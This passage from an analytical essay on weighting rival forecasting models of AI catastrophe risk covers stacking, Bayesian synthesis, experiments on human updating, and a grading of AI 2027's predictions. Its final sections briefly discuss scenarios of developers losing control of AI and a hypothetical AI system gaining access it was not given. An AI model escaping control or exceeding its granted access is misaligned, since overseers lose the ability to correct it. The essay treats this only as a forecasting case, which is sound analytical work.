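Stacking avoids the first problem because it judges the blend of models, not each model separately. With n past observations, the analyst chooses weights that add up to 1 and maximise the blend's average logarithmic score,

(1/n) × Σᵢ ln(w_A × p_A,ᵢ + w_B × p_B,ᵢ + w_C × p_C,ᵢ),

where p_A,ᵢ is the probability that A gave to observation i when fitted without it. Earlier versions of stacking mostly combined single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions.

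In the series of proxy questions, weights of 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B produce a forecast of exactly 0.70. Weights of 0.75 on B and 0.25 on C produce the same forecast and so the same score. The first set puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the second at 38%, and more questions of this kind could not show which set is better. Questions on which the models' forecasts varied in different ways would determine the weights, but weights that predict proxy events well might not suit catastrophe. With only one settled question, stacking would do worse still. If the event happened, stacking would put all the weight on B and set the risk at 50%.

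In Bayesian predictive synthesis, the analyst specifies how probable she finds each outcome given all the models' forecasts, then revises that relationship as outcomes arrive. If B's forecasts of research speed have been a third too high, she can scale them down before combining them. She can also allow for A and B making the same mistakes. Model averaging can't make either correction, and stacking can't remove a bias that all the models share.

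These corrections require a series of forecasts from each model alongside the outcomes. Kenichiro McAlinn and Mike West had such a series when they applied the method to US inflation in a 2019 paper, because economists have decades of quarterly figures. None exists for A, B and C, because catastrophe hasn't happened, the proxy questions differ from one another, and two of the three accounts behind the models give almost no dated forecasts. An analyst could still write down how she thinks each model errs, but the result would then depend on her judgement.

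Yao and colleagues prefer, where feasible, to build one larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases. For AI risk, such a model might have one parameter for the speed of research and another for how well safeguards work. Evidence about speed could then change the speed parameter without changing the other. Building this model would take more work than weighting three finished ones, but it might be a better use of a modeller's time than refining the weights.

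### How do people weigh rival models?

Bayes' rule requires only a line of arithmetic for three models, but people seldom follow it unaided. For *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) recruited 300 Americans online in April 2024. One of two "robots", which represented the rival models, was picked at random to fill two bags with six balls each, coloured purple or orange. A computer then picked a bag and drew a ball from it. Participants saw the ball and estimated the chance that it came from bag A. They knew how each robot would have filled the bags, but not which robot had done so. For each robot, the screen showed the correct probability if that robot had filled the bags, so participants only had to combine two numbers.

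In one task, the first robot would put six purple balls in bag A and one in bag B, while the second would put one in A and two in B. After a purple ball is drawn, the chance that it came from bag A is 86% under the first robot and 33% under the second. The first robot's bags contain seven purple balls and the second's contain three, so the first robot's weight should be 0.7. The right answer is therefore 0.7 × 86% + 0.3 × 33%, or 70%.

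Aina and Schneider worked out from each guess how the participant had weighted the robots. Over seven such tasks, these rules were the most common:

| Rule | Share of guesses | Bag A after a purple ball | Bag A after an orange ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the robot that fits the ball better | 33% | 86% | 56% |
| Weight the robots equally, whatever the ball | 18% | 60% | 28% |
| Use only the robot that fits the ball worse | 12% | 33% | 0% |
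| Bayes' rule | 8% | 70% | 36% |

A guess counts toward a rule's share if it is within two percentage points of the rule's answer. Aina and Schneider think most people who used the worse-fitting robot were trying to pick the better-fitting one but made a mistake.

Someone who follows the most common rule goes from 50% to 86% after a purple ball and to 56% after an orange one, so she becomes more confident in bag A whichever colour she sees. In half of the 300 cases where one of Aina and Schneider's participants saw both colours for the same pair of robots, the participant made this kind of error, guessing above 50% both times or below 50% both times. Yet the average guess was only 5 percentage points from the Bayesian answer, because errors in different directions partly cancelled out. A panel's average weights could therefore look sensible even if few members had updated sensibly.

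The pattern persisted when participants didn't know how likely each robot was at the start, and when there were three robots. Picking the best-fitting robot was the most common rule even when a third robot's prediction was the Bayesian answer.

An expert who treated A, B and C this way would put all her weight on B if the proxy event happened and all of it on C if it didn't. Her estimate of the risk of catastrophe would become 50% or 1%, instead of the 27% or 5% that Bayes' rule gives. Since she gives the event a probability of 0.40, her expected later estimate would be 20.6%, although today's is 14%. With Bayes' rule, her expected later estimate would equal today's.

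People seem to be much better at noticing that a model contradicts the data. Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, asked participants to choose between two investments, each recommended by an adviser with a different account of what caused what. One adviser might claim that the investment affected the payoff directly, and the other that it worked through a third variable. Participants could check these claims against 18 charts of data.

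Three-fifths of participants consistently rejected accounts that the data contradicted. Another fifth caught only contradictions visible in a simple comparison of two variables, and the rest made no consistent use of the data. Even those who succeeded mostly checked whether two things were related at all, rather than how strongly. When both accounts were wrong, people tended to choose the one with fewer contradictions rather than the one with the better recommendation. Those who couldn't rule out an account mostly chose the investment with the better worst case. Tripling the stakes didn't change these results.

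The participants in both experiments had no previous attachment to any of the models, whereas AI experts often do. Aina and Schneider also inferred the weights from guesses about the bag instead of asking for them directly, partly because asking might suggest that people ought to react to the ball. We can't tell from their results how well an expert would revise weights she had already written down.

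Still, it seems safer to ask an expert in advance how probable each proxy event is under A, B and C, and to do the multiplication for her once the outcome is known, than to ask her to revise her weights in her head. Recording the probabilities beforehand also stops her from deciding afterwards that her favourite model had predicted the event. If she objects to the calculated weights, the elicitor can ask which of her earlier probabilities she now thinks was wrong. Ambuehl and Thysen's results suggest also asking her what observation would flatly contradict each model.

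### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario behind model B, made enough dated forecasts for its own writers to grade them. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A pace of 100% would mean that reality was exactly on schedule. These are some of the comparisons:

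| Forecast | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue rate of the leading AI company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for that company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the results. Averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power gives 65%. Averaging over the 15 individual forecasts gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the 65% because seven of the 15 forecasts concern computing power, and it doesn't want one category to dominate. One measure, the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time, gives a pace of either 104% or 66%. The 104% comes from comparing reality with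 a typical run of the project's 2025 forecasting model, and the 66% from comparing it with a published graph that contained an error.

The grade for how much AI speeds up AI software research is even less reliable. It was low mainly because the scenario's starting value for early 2025 now looks too high. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it had published the scenario before the release of an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

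In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Some of the increase may come from dropping the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 and the computing forecasts for late 2025 from the grading. The update also records misses that a single figure for pace can't capture. For example, the scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this.

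Then, on 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) described progress as ahead of the scenario. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario didn't reach until five months later. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

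The size of the speedup is still an estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But the forecasters changed their predictions substantially in response, and they now all expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. One of their methods was to discard every run of their forecasting model that didn't match METR's estimate. This applies Bayes' rule within the model, so it shows what the model implies if the estimate is correct, but not whether a model that gave the estimate such a low probability is still the right one to use. To address this, they spend part of the update looking for what their model got wrong.

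Updating the weights by Bayes' rule requires the probability of the same result under each rival account, so a grade for one account isn't enough. Suppose a version of C had predicted 30% of the scenario's pace, while B predicted 100%, and each forecast had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. An actual pace of 65%, halfway between the two forecasts, would leave the ratio of their weights unchanged. A pace of 75% would triple the ratio in B's favour. Whether the 2025 results favour B would then depend on how the 15 forecasts are averaged, since averaging by category gives 65% and averaging them individually gives 75%.

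It also isn't clear that B should have predicted 100%. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AI with general human-level ability, but their median dates were later. Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario may therefore be close to what they expected.

### The same events under "AI as Normal Technology"

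No one can grade Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the same way, because it doesn't give a schedule. But their distinction between what AI can do and how it affects the world suggests how they could interpret these results. The scenario predicted that AI agents sold as personal assistants in 2025 would struggle to find users, and its writers counted this as a success. The normal-technology account also predicts slow adoption, so the result favours neither. Revenue slightly above the scenario's forecast is harder for C to explain, since it suggests that customers are adopting AI quickly. A faster pace inside one AI company counts against C only if C's definition limits how fast AI research can go.

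The comparison is harder still because the two camps agree about the period before a much more capable kind of system exists. Until then, they should give similar probabilities to most events, so observing those events should barely change the weights.

A related problem is that benchmark results may not distinguish between rival views about when human-level AI will arrive. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But a person can also expect human-level AI later because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. She could agree with *AI 2027* about every score, and her view would then lose no weight if those forecasts came true.

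The record does count against accounts that predicted slow progress in what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. An expert who gave C a high weight because she expected the technology to stall should lower that weight. She has less reason to lower it if she instead expects powerful AI to spread slowly through the economy.

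### Do accurate capability forecasts support a forecast of catastrophe?

They support it indirectly. If B's condition makes catastrophe more likely, evidence for the condition raises the overall risk, as in the move from 14% to 27%. But that calculation holds B's output at 50%, and observing the speed of research doesn't test that figure.

*AI 2027* has two endings, one disastrous and one not, that follow from the same events up to late 2027. Every forecast graded so far concerns those shared events, so even a perfect grade would support both endings equally.

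Suppose the expert splits B into two variants that make identical forecasts about research speed. In one, developers lose control and the risk is 50%; in the other, they keep control and the risk is 2%. If each variant starts with a weight of 0.10, the proxy event raises the mixture's risk from 9.2% to 16.2%. But the two variants remain equally likely, and would remain so even after a hundred correct forecasts about speed.

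The forecasts about control that the AI Futures Project has graded do little to help us choose between rival models. It judged that the scenario correctly described how companies train AI systems to follow written rules, but called this an easy prediction because it was already true when the scenario came out. A model gains no weight from predicting something that every rival also considers certain. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on the discussion forum LessWrong complained that benchmark scores and revenue can be checked, but nobody can grade the claim that an AI system is aligned (has the aims its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

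Smaller failures of control could provide some evidence sooner. The other proxy event in the earlier example was a government order to withdraw an AI system that had gained access it wasn't given. This event had a probability of 0.3 under B. If its probability were 0.4 under the variant in which developers lose control and 0.2 under the other, such an order would make the dangerous variant twice as likely as the safe one. An expert who disagreed could say which of those two probabilities she would change.
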